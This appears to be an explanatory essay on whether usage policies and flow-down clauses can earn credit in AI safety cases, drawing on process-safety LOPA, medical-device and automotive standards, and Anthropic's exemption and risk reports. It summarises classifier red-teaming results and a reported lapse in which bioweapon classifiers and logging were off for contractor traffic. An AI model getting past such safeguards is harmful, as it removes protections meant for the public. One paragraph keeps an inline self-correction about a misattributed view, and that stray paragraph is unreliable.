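# Acceptable-use policies and flow-down clauses as risk controls in AI safety cases

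## What usage restrictions are and what it means to count them as controls

A usage restriction is a term that limits what people may use an AI model for. Some restrictions forbid a use, such as designing weapons, and others attach conditions to it, as with giving medical advice. Developers write these restrictions into their terms of service and licences, and some oblige customers to pass the same rules on to their own customers. Developers and governments have also taken up the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Anyone who writes a safety case for an AI model has to decide whether to count usage restrictions among the measures that lower risk, or to treat them as legal boilerplate and rest the argument on other things. That decision depends largely on how far the developer's contracts reach.

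### From the developer to the hospital

In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, which makes software for hospital patient records, announced that they would build generative AI into Epic's product. The arrangement combines Epic's software with Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud (Microsoft, 2023). One of the resulting features automatically drafts replies to messages, and UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to deploy it.

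OpenAI is the developer in this chain and Microsoft a reseller. Epic is the deployer, the firm that builds on the model, and the hospital with its staff is the end user. (If Epic supplied another software firm, which then sold to the hospital, that firm would be a sub-deployer.)

Under Microsoft's standard terms, the chain has three contracts: one between OpenAI and Microsoft, one between Microsoft and its cloud customer Epic, and one between Epic and each hospital. Microsoft's terms for individual models license the models it sells as part of the customer's agreement for the cloud service. The sale gives OpenAI no contract with Epic, the hospital, the nurse who reads the draft, or the patient who receives it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit building or offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. That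 rule binds the nurse only if Microsoft has included a similar rule in its terms, Epic has repeated it to the hospital, and the hospital has told its staff.

Two parties to a contract can partly close the gap by naming an outsider as a third-party beneficiary, with a right to enforce some of the terms. Microsoft gives this right to xAI for the Grok models and to Meta for certain Llama models, so either company could act against a Microsoft customer even if it had never signed a contract with that customer. Microsoft's entry for Mistral's models contains restrictions but no such right.

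Whether a customer has a contract with the developer also depends on how the model is sold. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, while Anthropic sells its own Claude models. A software firm that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and has a contract with the developer. Buying through an ordinary reseller can have the same result. US government buyers can order Claude from Carahsoft, but Anthropic's terms govern what they do with the model.

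The developer's contract binds its customer but not the customer's users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that its rules apply to the end users of products that integrate Claude, but a hospital that buys such a product from a software firm has agreed to nothing with Anthropic unless the firm required it to. Anthropic does have leverage over the firm, because the Bedrock terms allow it to suspend the firm's access if any of the firm's users breaks the policy.

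A hospital can now accept OpenAI's terms directly by buying ChatGPT for Healthcare from OpenAI. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports how health-system executives reacted to a new link between that product and Epic's records. The same hospital might therefore have a contract with OpenAI for one tool but not for another that appears on the same screen.

### The forms a restriction takes

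Most developers use an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses and required precautions. The policy binds customers because the developer incorporates it into its terms of service or licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model and list uses outside its intended scope, but a model card is not a contract, so a customer who ignores one is not in breach of it.

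A behavioral-use clause is a licence term that permits use of a model only if the licensee avoids certain uses. For example, customers who get Llama from Microsoft agree not to use it, or let others use it, for activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including military and nuclear applications. Klyman notes that developers increasingly attach standardized behavioral-use clauses to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. He also counts such clauses as acceptable-use policies, so the two labels overlap in the literature.

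A flow-down clause requires a party to impose the same obligations on the parties it supplies or hires. Microsoft's terms include one for Black Forest Labs, which develops image models. A customer that builds the models into an application must bind its end users to an enforceable agreement, and must immediately cut off any end user whom it knows, or whom Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects, to be in breach. The agreement must protect Black Forest Labs, rather than the public, at least as well as the developer's own terms do. Anthropic's wording on Bedrock is looser, saying that the customer "and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy. This makes the customer responsible for what its users do and gives it a motive to restrain them, but that sentence does not require it to sign an agreement with them.

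### Rules for users and rules for models

All these terms apply to people, but developers also set rules for the model itself. They train it to refuse certain requests (refusal training) and run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Klyman calls the standard behind such measures a model behavior policy and distinguishes it from the acceptable-use policy. The two overlap only partly. Developers often train a model to refuse what their policies forbid, but many also train their models to be polite without forbidding users to produce impolite text.

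Some rules for users concern facts that no model can observe. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI-generated medical recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. A model that drafts a reply to a patient produces the same text whether or not a nurse then reviews it. Anthropic also tells users that being blocked, as when a model refuses a request, does not by itself indicate a violation.

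This difference affects what a safety case can claim. While the developer's safeguards are in place, a refusal applies to anyone who sends the request, with or without a contract, and testers can measure how often it fails. A usage term restrains only people who are bound by it or at least persuaded to follow it, and testers can't measure its failure rate in the same way. Reliance on terms also varies by customer. Anthropic lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and when any developer relaxes a block for a vetted customer, preventing misuse depends more on the vetting and the terms.

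### Controls and credit

A control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. Credit is the risk reduction that a safety argument attributes to a control. Other industries used such arguments before they were applied to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Whether a usage restriction counts as a control has become a more pressing question as AI models have grown more capable. The developer of a weak model can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in this argument should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds, and that the safety case may then need to rest on safeguards against misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*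 (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise argues that a developer needs explicit mitigations once a model has dangerous capabilities.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to quantify the credit given to safeguards. In its example, a developer must argue that an AI assistant does not help novices cause large-scale harm. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful attempt, times the chance of success, averaged over the amounts of time that people are willing to invest. Safeguards lower the chance of success by taking up time that a person could otherwise spend on the harmful project. The credit for the safeguards is, in effect, the difference between expected damage without them and expected damage with them.

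Their hypothetical developer relies on refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, account bans with reports to the authorities, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and quick repairs. Omitting a usage policy from this list makes sense within their model, since a sentence in the terms of service doesn't delay a determined person. A ban does cause delay, which they propose to measure with a separate test. But a developer normally bans people for breaking rules, so the policy is the basis for the bans even though the model doesn't count it as a control.

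Leaving the policy out of a safety case may understate the policy's value, but if a developer includes it carelessly, Feakins and her co-authors would be right to see "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a safety case that becomes a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamps a decision. A prohibition is about the easiest thing a developer can add to a safety case.

*In the paragraph above, I gave Feakins a pronoun the source does not support and implied a view on usage restrictions that the paper does not state. It should read:* Leaving the policy out of a safety case may understate its value, but including it carelessly is also risky, because a prohibition is about the easiest thing a developer can add. Feakins and colleagues repeat safety engineers' warning against "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

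### How a term can lower risk

A term can lower risk directly if people obey it. Klyman thinks this is plausible for companies, which are wary of legal trouble, but much less so for the average individual. A hospital has lawyers and a reputation to lose, so it may well comply. Clymer and colleagues model novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and these people have little reason to care about terms of service. Even when users comply, a safety case can credit the term only for behavior that it changes. If the hospital would have had a clinician check every draft anyway, the rule has not made patients safer.

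A term can also work indirectly, by giving the developer grounds to monitor, suspend or sue. Anthropic's customers on Bedrock must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and use, and must cover certain third-party claims over uses that violate the policy. Anthropic can suspend a customer once it reasonably believes that a violation is under way. It can also end the contract without any violation on 30 days' notice, so the policy adds mainly speed to its power to cut customers off. A safety case that already credits account bans must not also credit the policy for those bans.

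### The links that must hold

Suppose a patient asks about a dose and the model drafts a wrong answer. Four conditions must hold for the rule about licensed professionals to prevent harm.

1. **The term covers the harmful use.** Advice on one patient's dose probably falls under the rule. A general explanation of the drug might not, even if it misleads the patient.
2. **The term reaches the party concerned.** The nurse is three contracts away from OpenAI, and each firm on the way may drop or soften the rule.
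3. **The party obeys, or someone sees the breach.** OpenAI is badly placed to see it, since Microsoft does not make Azure customers' prompts and outputs available to the developer. Microsoft does its own abuse monitoring, but a record of the draft would not reveal whether the nurse had read it.
4. **Someone acts on the breach before the harm occurs.** The patient may take the wrong dose that evening. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, by comparison, a dispute can go to arbitration only after 45 days of attempted settlement.

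The fourth link is unnecessary if people obey the restriction. Otherwise, detection and response must both succeed, and how fast they must be depends on the harm. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards collapse, so they allow the developer a month to respond, but the patient has no such margin.

The links can also fail together. A firm that ignores a rule is unlikely to pass it on carefully or report its own breach, so estimating each link separately and multiplying the results may give too favorable a figure.

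How much credit, if any, should such a chain get in a safety case? Engineers who protect chemical plants from fires and explosions face a similar question about written procedures, and they count a procedure as a safeguard only if it passes strict tests.

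## When process safety lets a procedure count as a safeguard

The strict tests for procedures come from process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials.

### Why instructions rank low

Safety specialists rank measures against a hazard in a hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists five levels, starting with the most effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. At a petrol depot, elimination would mean storing no petrol, and substitution would mean storing something less flammable. An engineering control is a physical measure, such as a valve that shuts automatically when a tank is full. An administrative control is a rule for people, such as a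 written instruction to watch the level and stop the pump in time. Flame-resistant clothing is personal protective equipment. A usage restriction is an administrative control because it works only if people follow it.

According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls need little action from users and prevent users from interfering with the control. The automatic valve closes even if the operator is tired or has never read the manual, whereas the instruction depends on someone remembering it at every filling. An older NIOSH page adds that administrative controls may cost little to set up but a great deal to sustain.

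The hierarchy tells an engineer what to try first. It does not say how much an instruction is worth once the plant has one. Chemical companies developed a method for that question in the 1990s, layer of protection analysis, and some of them had a practical motive. According to Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, early standards would have forced companies to install automatic shutdown systems on plants that other safeguards already protected adequately. The companies needed a way to show what those other safeguards contributed. (William Bridges and Art Dowell helped to originate the method and now work at a consultancy that advises on it.)

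### Multiplying the layers

The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, with one cause and one consequence. The first step is to estimate how often the initiating event occurs, meaning the failure that starts the sequence. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers that could stop the sequence and gives each a probability of failure on demand. The estimate is a simple product:

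accident frequency = initiating-event frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

If the result exceeds the company's target, the plant needs another layer of protection. The inputs are rough estimates, usually powers of ten, so the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Suppose a tank begins to overfill 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. An alarm sounds and the operator should close a valve, but this response fails 1 time in 10. A separate automatic trip, which shuts off the flow, fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident every 10,000 years.

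Now suppose the company's target is 0.00001. The company could buy another automatic device. For far less money, it could point out that a written procedure already tells the operator to check the tank gauge during filling, and claim that this check also fails only 1 time in 10. The calculation then meets the target, although nothing at the plant has changed.

The claim is wrong if the same operator performs both tasks. The formula should use the chance that the operator skips the check *given that* they have missed the alarm, and that chance may be far higher than 1 in 10. Someone who misses an alarm because they are ill or dealing with another emergency will probably miss the gauge as well. If the operator skips the check half the times they miss the alarm, the procedure halves the accident frequency instead of cutting it tenfold as the company claimed, and if they skip it every time, the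 procedure contributes nothing.

The alarm response itself loses its credit if the operator caused the overfill, for example by sending the fuel to the wrong tank.

| Assumption | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm response and automatic trip are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Company also counts the written check as independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
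| Operator who misses the alarm always misses the check | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.0001 |
| The same operator's mistake started the overfill | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |

The second and fourth rows differ by a factor of 100, and the equipment is identical in both.

### The tests for an independent protection layer

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the method's main textbook in 2001 and a companion volume on initiating events and protection layers in 2015. AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario regardless of what started it and of what any other layer does. It lists seven core attributes:

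- **Independence:** no shared cause disables the layer along with another layer or with the equipment whose failure began the sequence.
- **Functionality:** the layer works under the conditions in which the accident would occur.
- **Integrity:** the layer can deliver the risk reduction that the analyst claims for it.
- **Reliability:** it operates as intended for a stated period.
- **Auditability:** someone can inspect records and test results to check the claim.
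- **Access security:** unauthorized people cannot alter or disable it.
- **Management of change:** the plant reviews any modification before making it.

A human action can pass these tests. According to Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the 2015 guidelines require the action to be independent of the other layers and the person to be strong and quick enough to carry it out. The site must test the response periodically and keep data that support the claimed failure probability. Auditors then check the testing, typically after one year and every five years after that.

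Independence is the hardest of these requirements for people to meet. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) rule out the operator who made the initial mistake and everyone else in the same work group, including supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. For the same reason, they usually treat maintenance and operations staff as one group. A second group counts as a check only if it shares no staff with the first and has an incentive to find and report mistakes. Audits and near-miss reports must also show that it does find and report them. Bridges and Clark allow some exceptions, for instance when a reminder alarm sounds again while there is still time to act.

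Equipment can fail the same test. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a petrol overfill at a unit that recovers fuel vapour. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when that system did.

### How often people make mistakes

The standard form of the analysis assigns a human response a failure probability of at least 0.1. The 2001 textbook, with AIChE's corrections, gives a relief valve 0.01, provided that the design is adequate and the plant inspects and maintains the valve.

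The human figure draws on a handbook that Swain and Guttmann compiled for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. Bridges and Clark reproduce its estimates of how often people leave out an item of a written procedure. Workers who tick off each item leave out an estimated 1 in 1,000 on a list of up to ten items and 3 in 1,000 on a longer list. Without ticking, the rates are 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When workers should use a written procedure but don't, they leave out an estimated 1 item in 20, which is 5 to 50 times the rate for workers who do use one.

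Swain and Guttmann drew on several kinds of source, only some of them empirical. A small set of records from one chemical company fits their range. Its staff made seven errors in 17 startups across four processes, following procedures of 46 to 71 steps. That is an average of about 7 errors per 1,000 steps. Four of the seven errors could have led to an accident.

Responding to an alarm is harder than following a list because the operator must work out what has gone wrong. Bridges and colleagues cite the handbook's figures for staff in a nuclear control room, who have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes available and a 99% chance with 40. Nuclear control rooms always have several operators on hand, and many chemical plants do not, which is one reason to be cautious about claiming a failure probability below 0.1 even when there is plenty of time. Specialists sometimes justify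 0.01 when more than 40 minutes are available, but only through a much more detailed study.

All these rates assume good conditions, including accurate procedures, regular practice and rested staff. Bridges and Clark doubt that many chemical plants meet these conditions, and estimate that poor control of a single factor, such as fatigue or communication, can multiply the error rate by 3 to 50. They estimate a start-up error rate of roughly 1 in 5 at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in March 2005.

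### Why the paperwork earns nothing by itself

The 2001 textbook lists training, procedures and signs among the safeguards that analysts should not normally count as independent protection layers. Teaching slides from Purdue University also exclude training, and they allow credit for the operator only once.

Training still matters, because the figure of 0.1 for an alarm response applies only to trained operators. Bridges and Clark assume that an operator will certainly fail if the written procedure omits the step, if initial training did not emphasize it, or if the operator has not practised it often enough. Procedure and training are therefore conditions for any credit, and an analyst who gives them a separate factor counts them twice. A sign is weaker still, because it cannot close a valve or stop a pump. Its effect depends on a reader, who may belong to a layer that the analyst has already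 counted.

Plants often have a manual valve next to a relief valve so that staff can isolate the relief valve for maintenance. The relief valve is useless if someone leaves the manual valve closed, so plants seal the manual valve open and tag it. This administrative control has an unusually clear record. Several companies compared their own data while the 2015 guidelines were in preparation, and Bridges and colleagues report that these sites found the manual valve wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time, with the tag still in place. The relief valves themselves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, so the tagged valve could easily be the weaker part. The committee writing the guidelines gave the combination a failure probability of 0.1. A site could claim a lower probability if independent auditing showed that staff left the valve closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installed something more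 reliable than a tag.

### Fifteen analyses after Buncefield

In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour exploded. A draft document from UKOPA (2008), the association of UK onshore pipeline operators, repeats a recommendation made after the explosion that depots should fit automatic overfill prevention that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauges. Depot operators carried out layer of protection analyses to decide how reliable these systems had to be, and sent the analyses to HSE.

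HSE gave 15 of these analyses to its laboratory for review. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (research report RR716), examined seven of them in detail and tabulated data from all 15. The reviewers relied on documents that they took at face value, so the review can show that an argument was weak but not whether a particular tank was safe.

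In all 15 studies, analysts had copied figures from tables in an international standard without enough justification for using them at their own site. This was the most common fault, and it mattered most for human error, which dominated many of the estimates. Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarms that both needed an operator to respond.

Multiplying small probabilities can mislead. One company received 14 shipments of ethanol a year and estimated how often a ship would deliver too much. It multiplied 14 by 0.001 for a ship carrying more than its documents stated, 0.001 for an inspector missing the excess, and 0.1 for an operator failing to notice during the transfer. The result was about one such event in 700,000 years. The analysts had treated the errors as independent, and they may have counted the operator's monitoring again as a protection layer.

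A second company used a formal method to estimate the error rate for each task, and concluded that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank about nine times in 192 deliveries a year. The first company's initiating events added up to 0.0002 a year and the second's to nearly 12. That is about a 50,000-fold difference, far more than a difference in the number of deliveries can explain. Chambers and colleagues thought the first company's figures were too low and the second's possibly too high.

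The reviewers also found the error from the tank example at one site, where the same operator apparently responded to both the ordinary high-level alarm and the independent one above it. The company had claimed failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.085 and multiplied them. The reviewers said it should count only one of the two layers, which raises the estimated accident frequency roughly tenfold.

Another company had multiplied its estimated accident frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these factors made the site look ten times safer, and the reviewers suggested removing both. A further study took credit for gas detectors that had not yet been installed.

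Chambers and colleagues accepted some credit for people. Two of the studies gave the alarm and the operator a failure probability of 0.1 each, and assumed that the layer fails if either does. The combined figure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which the reviewers thought might be reasonable as a minimum, though neither company had evidence for it. The reviewers also wanted a formal, auditable procedure behind each response. Using 0.19 instead of 0.1 would nearly double the estimated accident rate for the tank in the worked example.

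Most of the studies recommended a more reliable protection system, typically one that closes the inlet valve automatically. The reviewers agreed, partly because the data were so uncertain.

### How a human response can earn credit

Some companies give no credit to human responses. Bridges and colleagues think this goes too far, because instruments also fail and a person can recognize a false alarm that would make an automatic system shut down the plant. They are equally critical of sites that claim a failure probability of 0.1 merely for having a procedure and a training program, and they prefer a drill as evidence.

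At three chemical companies, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. The published sample covers 12 kinds of alarm and 98 drills, with no failures. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, within limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

Some alarms were drilled only five times. Five successes in five drills are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Pooling all 98 successes lowers that upper limit to about 3%, but this is valid only if the responses are similar, as the sites argue they are. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise the pooled limit to about 6%. The drills also began when the operator received the card, so they did not measure how often operators fail to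 notice an alarm.

Drills take little working time. Bridges and Clark give the example of a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms, where testing every operator on every alarm once a year takes 2,600 ten-minute drills. That is about 22 hours per operator, or 1% of working time, and the sites believed that testing a sample of 5% to 10% might be enough.

Where drills are impractical, Bridges and colleagues propose calculating the failure probability. They multiply an error rate of 0.0008 by a practice factor, roughly (250/*n*)<sup>0.6</sup> for an operator who practises *n* times a year, and then by penalties for poor conditions. With one practice a year and ideal conditions, the failure probability is about 0.022. Slight fatigue doubles it, and a lack of standard rules for spoken communication triples it when several people must coordinate. Bridges and colleagues say both conditions are normal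 in the industry. Together they raise the probability to 0.13, above the limit of 0.1, so the response gets no credit. A second practice each year lowers it to 0.087, and the response qualifies. The formula is a consultancy's own and its precision is doubtful, but it makes credit depend on working conditions that someone can inspect.

The basic method does not allow a failure probability below 0.1 for even a well-drilled response, and the same engineers recommend physical devices where the consequences of an error would be too serious. One such device is a captive key. A worker can remove it only when one valve is in the correct position and needs it to move the next valve, so the key enforces the order of steps that a procedure only describes. The engineers put its failure probability at 0.01 and its price at $500 to $1,000.

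### Instructions for medical devices

A chemical plant can drill its own staff, but a company that sells medical devices to hospitals has much less control over the people who receive its instructions. An AI developer that sells access to a model is in a similar position. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the measures a manufacturer should take. Safe design comes first, followed by protective measures such as guards or alarms, and then "information for safety", which includes warnings and instructions.

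The 2007 edition nevertheless treated such information as a way to reduce risk. The 2012 European edition kept the main text but added annexes comparing it with EU law. The directive then in force required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, meaning those that remained after all protective measures. The annex on that directive concluded that telling users about these risks could not reduce them, and instructed manufacturers not to count information given to users as additional risk reduction.

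This interpretation of a legal text did not rest on evidence about how users behave. It also conflated two kinds of information. A warning to keep a device away from an MRI scanner can prevent an accident if the user obeys it, whereas a statement that a certain share of implants fail only tells the patient about the risk.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 separates information for safety from the disclosure of residual risks. It keeps information for safety last in its order of priority, adds user training at the same level, and still counts both as risk controls. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices uses the same order and has a separate duty to disclose residual risks. The European annexes of 2021, which link the 2019 edition to that regulation, do not repeat the earlier prohibition.

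Manufacturers can therefore claim some risk reduction for instructions again, but they must verify that the instructions are effective. Under IEC 62366-1, the companion standard on usability, a manufacturer that relies on information for safety must establish that the intended users can perceive and understand it, and that it supports correct use. Such testing can show that nurses are able to follow an instruction, but not that a busy ward will keep following it for years. Makers of railway and car components face a similar problem, and they make some of the customer's duties formal conditions of the component's safety argument.

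## Safety arguments that depend on what deployers do

A firm that sells brake controllers to several carmakers cannot know every car its product will be used in. It still has to argue that the controller is safe, and the argument depends on facts about the car, such as its weight and how soon the driver learns of a fault. Suppliers of car, railway and industrial equipment therefore write down their assumptions and make the customer check them.

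### Duties that come with a component

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier develops the part based on assumptions about what a vehicle will require of it and how the design around it will work. A carmaker that buys the part must establish that these assumptions hold in its own car. If an assumption does not hold, the carmaker has to change the car, get the part changed, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

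Suppose the supplier assumes that another unit will detect within a second that the controller has stopped sending signals, and will warn the driver. The controller's design can't guarantee this, so its safety argument is incomplete until the carmaker identifies the unit and produces a test showing that it reacts in time.

The European railway standard EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling equipment, makes the handover more explicit. The supplier's safety case lists safety-related application conditions, which are things others must do when they configure, install, operate or maintain the equipment. A signalling firm that builds the equipment into a larger system writes its own safety case. For each condition on the supplier's list, the firm must either show that it has fulfilled the condition or add it to its own list for the next party. For example, a requirement to inspect a relay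 every six months may pass from the relay's maker through the signalling firm to the railway operator, but a safety case has to account for it at each step.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual with each component they declare compliant. The manual gives failure rates along with the restrictions and maintenance on which those rates depend. For a simple device that stands idle until an emergency, engineers approximate the average probability of failure on demand as

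probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the device cannot detect by itself and T is the time between the tests that would reveal them. If λ is one failure per million hours and the plant tests the device every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044. If the plant tests it only every ten years, the probability is about 0.044. The device is identical, and the customer's neglect has made it ten times less dependable. The supplier can work out in advance what the customer's duty is worth, and an inspector can find out from the test records whether the customer performs it.

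A flow-down clause resembles a condition carried forward in that each firm passes the duty to the next, but it does not oblige firms to account for that duty. A deployer that accepts a usage policy promises to follow it, but does not normally have to show anyone that it has done so, and seldom writes a safety case in which it could.

### Partners and trusted users in Anthropic's 2025 policy

AI developers have their own frameworks for severe risks, and for a time Anthropic's included something close to application conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two of the standard's seven criteria concerned other organizations.

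One criterion covered models running in a partner's environment, where safeguards might differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic had to document how these models would still meet the other criteria. A second criterion covered trusted users who receive a version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had to demonstrate that a different set of controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance", and it suggested user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident procedures.

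Equivalence is a demanding test because the developer must say what the missing safeguard achieved and show that the substitute achieves as much. But Anthropic bore the whole burden of proof. A railway operator has to answer for the conditions in its supplier's safety case, whereas under this policy a cloud company or trusted customer answered only to Anthropic, on whatever terms the two had agreed.

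Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argues that the company met the standard. The public version has one line on partners' environments, which states that Anthropic has documented the matter internally and is withholding the documentation for confidentiality. Partners may well have received detailed instructions, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguards a partner runs or who repairs them, so they have no independent basis for giving this part of the argument any weight.

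Anthropic disclosed more about trusted users. Its staff vet each applicant by hand, checking whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. The company considered it unlikely that a malicious person would obtain an exemption or steal an exempt customer's credentials, because it vets applicants, continues to monitor exempt customers, sets security requirements for them and searches for leaked credentials.

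These measures are sensible, but there is much less evidence for them than for the classifiers they replace. Anthropic reported that 339 outside testers got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions, and that only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work each. The public report has no such test for vetting. One could submit fictitious applications and count how many are approved. Without such a figure, the claim that the measures are "equivalent" rests on the judgment of the people who run the vetting.

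The idea predates the 2025 policy. Anthropic (2026) keeps a non-binding plan from October 2024 on its policy page. Under that plan, vetting a partner for trustworthiness and a beneficial purpose serves as a "compensating control" when the partner's work requires weaker safeguards. The vetting can compensate for those safeguards only if it remains valid after the partner hires new staff or starts a new project.

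### Ten thousand exemptions and an unwritten assumption

Exemptions are no longer rare. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 Risk Report that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them. US government users on secret and top-secret networks are also exempt, with no fixed limit on their number. All other exemptions covered a few hundred people.

The government users hold security clearances, which the government reviews, and work on accredited networks at approved sites. Anthropic relies on another organization to vet them, but these conditions can be verified, and the vetting has records and consequences independent of the company.

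The life sciences company is a harder case. Until November 2025, Anthropic granted exemptions to large organizations as a whole. It now grants them to individual employees who can show a need, but still reviews the organization's security. This considerably narrows the group of exempt users, but the employer presumably still holds much of the information about each person, such as who has changed jobs or is under investigation. An application condition would require the employer to report such changes within a stated time, and a safety case would cite the reports.

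The safety argument in the same Risk Report relies little on the usage policy itself. For its less capable models, Anthropic lists the policy and its enforcement first among baseline protections, but says it gives little detail because the models have limited capacity to contribute to a catastrophe. The low risk rating therefore depends on the models' limited capabilities. For the more capable models, the published list covers classifiers, access controls, rewards for reported weaknesses and security for the model itself, but has no separate entry for the policy.

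In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had unknowingly relied on other firms for part of its safety argument. The firms had vetted contractors who converse with models and rate their answers to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the kind of people the safeguards were meant to stop. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

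Although contractors are suppliers rather than deployers, the argument depended on their conduct just as other arguments depend on a deployer's. With the classifiers off, the vendors' hiring checks were the main thing keeping dangerous people away from the model, and nobody had told the vendors that their checks had to be good enough for that. Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. A list of application conditions would have helped only if someone had first noticed that the argument depended on the vendors' checks.

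The company then had a model search the affected conversations. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other, similar undetected gaps more likely. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply at very large scale.

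### What developers' frameworks now ask for

Anthropic has since dropped the criterion on partners' environments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It no longer prescribes a list of controls, which Anthropic came to regard as too rigid, and instead calls for strong arguments about risk. Periodic Risk Reports must describe the safeguards on every model they cover and discuss how well these work. The company must then track and report any noteworthy changes from what a report describes. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, still reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. A Risk Report could cover partners thoroughly, but the policy no longer requires anyone to address them by name.

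The new version does mention Usage Policy violations in its recommendations for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Under these recommendations, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behavior "and/or" measures to quickly detect and act on violations, with a strong case that people cannot reliably and sustainably get around these safeguards.

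A developer could thus meet the recommendation through model restrictions alone. A developer that relies on enforcement must show that it detects violations and acts on them quickly, which a policy's wording cannot show. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee it. Its plan for this threshold relies on classifiers, access controls for exempt users, testing and security.

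At a much higher threshold, where AI could automate most AI research, Anthropic recommends a usage policy for a developer's own staff, backed by strong internal controls, compartmentalization or monitoring so that not even the chief executive can get around it. A company can dismiss its employees and monitor their work computers. If Anthropic thinks a written rule alone is not enough for them, it is hard to see why one would be enough for a deployer's customers.

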